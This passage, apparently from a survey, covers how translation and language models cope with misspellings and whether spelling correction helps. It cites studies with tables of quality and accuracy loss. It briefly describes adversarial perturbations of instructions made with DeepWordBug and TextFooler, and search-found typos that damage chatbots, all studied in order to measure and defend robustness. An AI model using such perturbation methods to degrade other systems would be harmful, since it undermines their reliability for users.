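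On tasks with little training data, such as finding names and labelling parts of speech, automatic correction worked better than training with errors. On all the tasks the researchers compared, the ordinary system was still the best choice for nearly clean text. The other two overtook it at different points, but never later than about 5% of words edited. The amount of error mattered far more than the mixture of error types, which suggests that an error generator needs to get the error rate right first.

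### Newer models and correction

Larger models have become much more robust to ordinary misspellings, often without training designed for it. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, swapped two letters in a growing share of words and measured the effect with COMET, an automatic score of translation quality. The table shows the English-to-French results, with a fitted estimate of how many COMET points each system would lose if every word contained a swap.

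| System | Score on clean text | Points lost with a swap in every word |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS, a small system for one language pair | 87.7 | 71.0 |
| NLLB, a 3.3-billion-parameter translator | 88.1 | 21.8 |
| Tower, a 7-billion-parameter language model | 88.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | 4.5 |

Size does not fully explain the difference, since two multilingual translators of about the same size (1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters) reacted very differently to swaps. Models that handled generated typos better also tended to handle real ones better. When Peters and Martins compared translations of social-media posts with translations of hand-corrected versions, GPT-3.5 lost the least quality and OPUS the most. But these are average-case results, and when Gan and colleagues tested chatbots, typos found by search did far more damage than random ones.

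Peters and Martins also tried correcting the spelling before translation. When at least half of the words contained errors, a large neural corrector raised OPUS's score by more than 40 points in some cases. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 became slightly worse. On Reddit posts, where only about 2% of the English words were misspelled, correction lowered every system's score by at least one point. A corrector can wrongly change an unusual word, and the posts had too few real errors to make up for this.

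In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025), Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues had a language model repair its own instructions before following them. They used DeepWordBug and TextFooler to alter the instructions for three classification tasks, and tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and Flan-T5, an older Google model. The figures are the share of accuracy lost, averaged over both models.

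| Defence | Typos | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| The model repairs its instructions | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| A model trained for repair, used repeatedly | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Replacing words to make the instruction more predictable | 11.0% | 18.2% |

The model's own repairs removed most of the damage from typos but only about a quarter of the damage from synonyms. "Clahsify" is an obvious misspelling that is easy to correct, but a reader who sees "Estimating the emotion" cannot tell that the original was "Evaluate the sentiment". The attacks appear to have targeted the models without the repair step, so an attacker who knew about that step might do more damage.

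Correcting misspelled questions does not always help newer models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two simple measures on Korean exam questions, running a grammar corrector first and warning the model that the question might contain typos. Neither reliably improved accuracy, and in several cases they lowered it.

Some developers still correct every message. *chATLAS* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists on ATLAS, a particle-physics experiment at CERN. Before it searches the experiment's documents, a small OpenAI model corrects the spelling of each question and fills in what words such as "it" refer to. Correcting the spelling makes sense here because a misspelled technical term could lead the search to the wrong documents. The developers rejected a method that expanded the question because it often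 added invented details.

In the Korean tests, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on both misspelled and clean questions. In the GPT-5.4 tests described earlier, by contrast, typos did more harm when the model reasoned at length. To save computation, the researchers turned on step-by-step reasoning only when a detector found signs of a typo in the model's internal state. This kept most of the accuracy gain. The detector worked poorly for missing spaces, which left little trace in the internal state, even though reasoning would have helped with those questions too.
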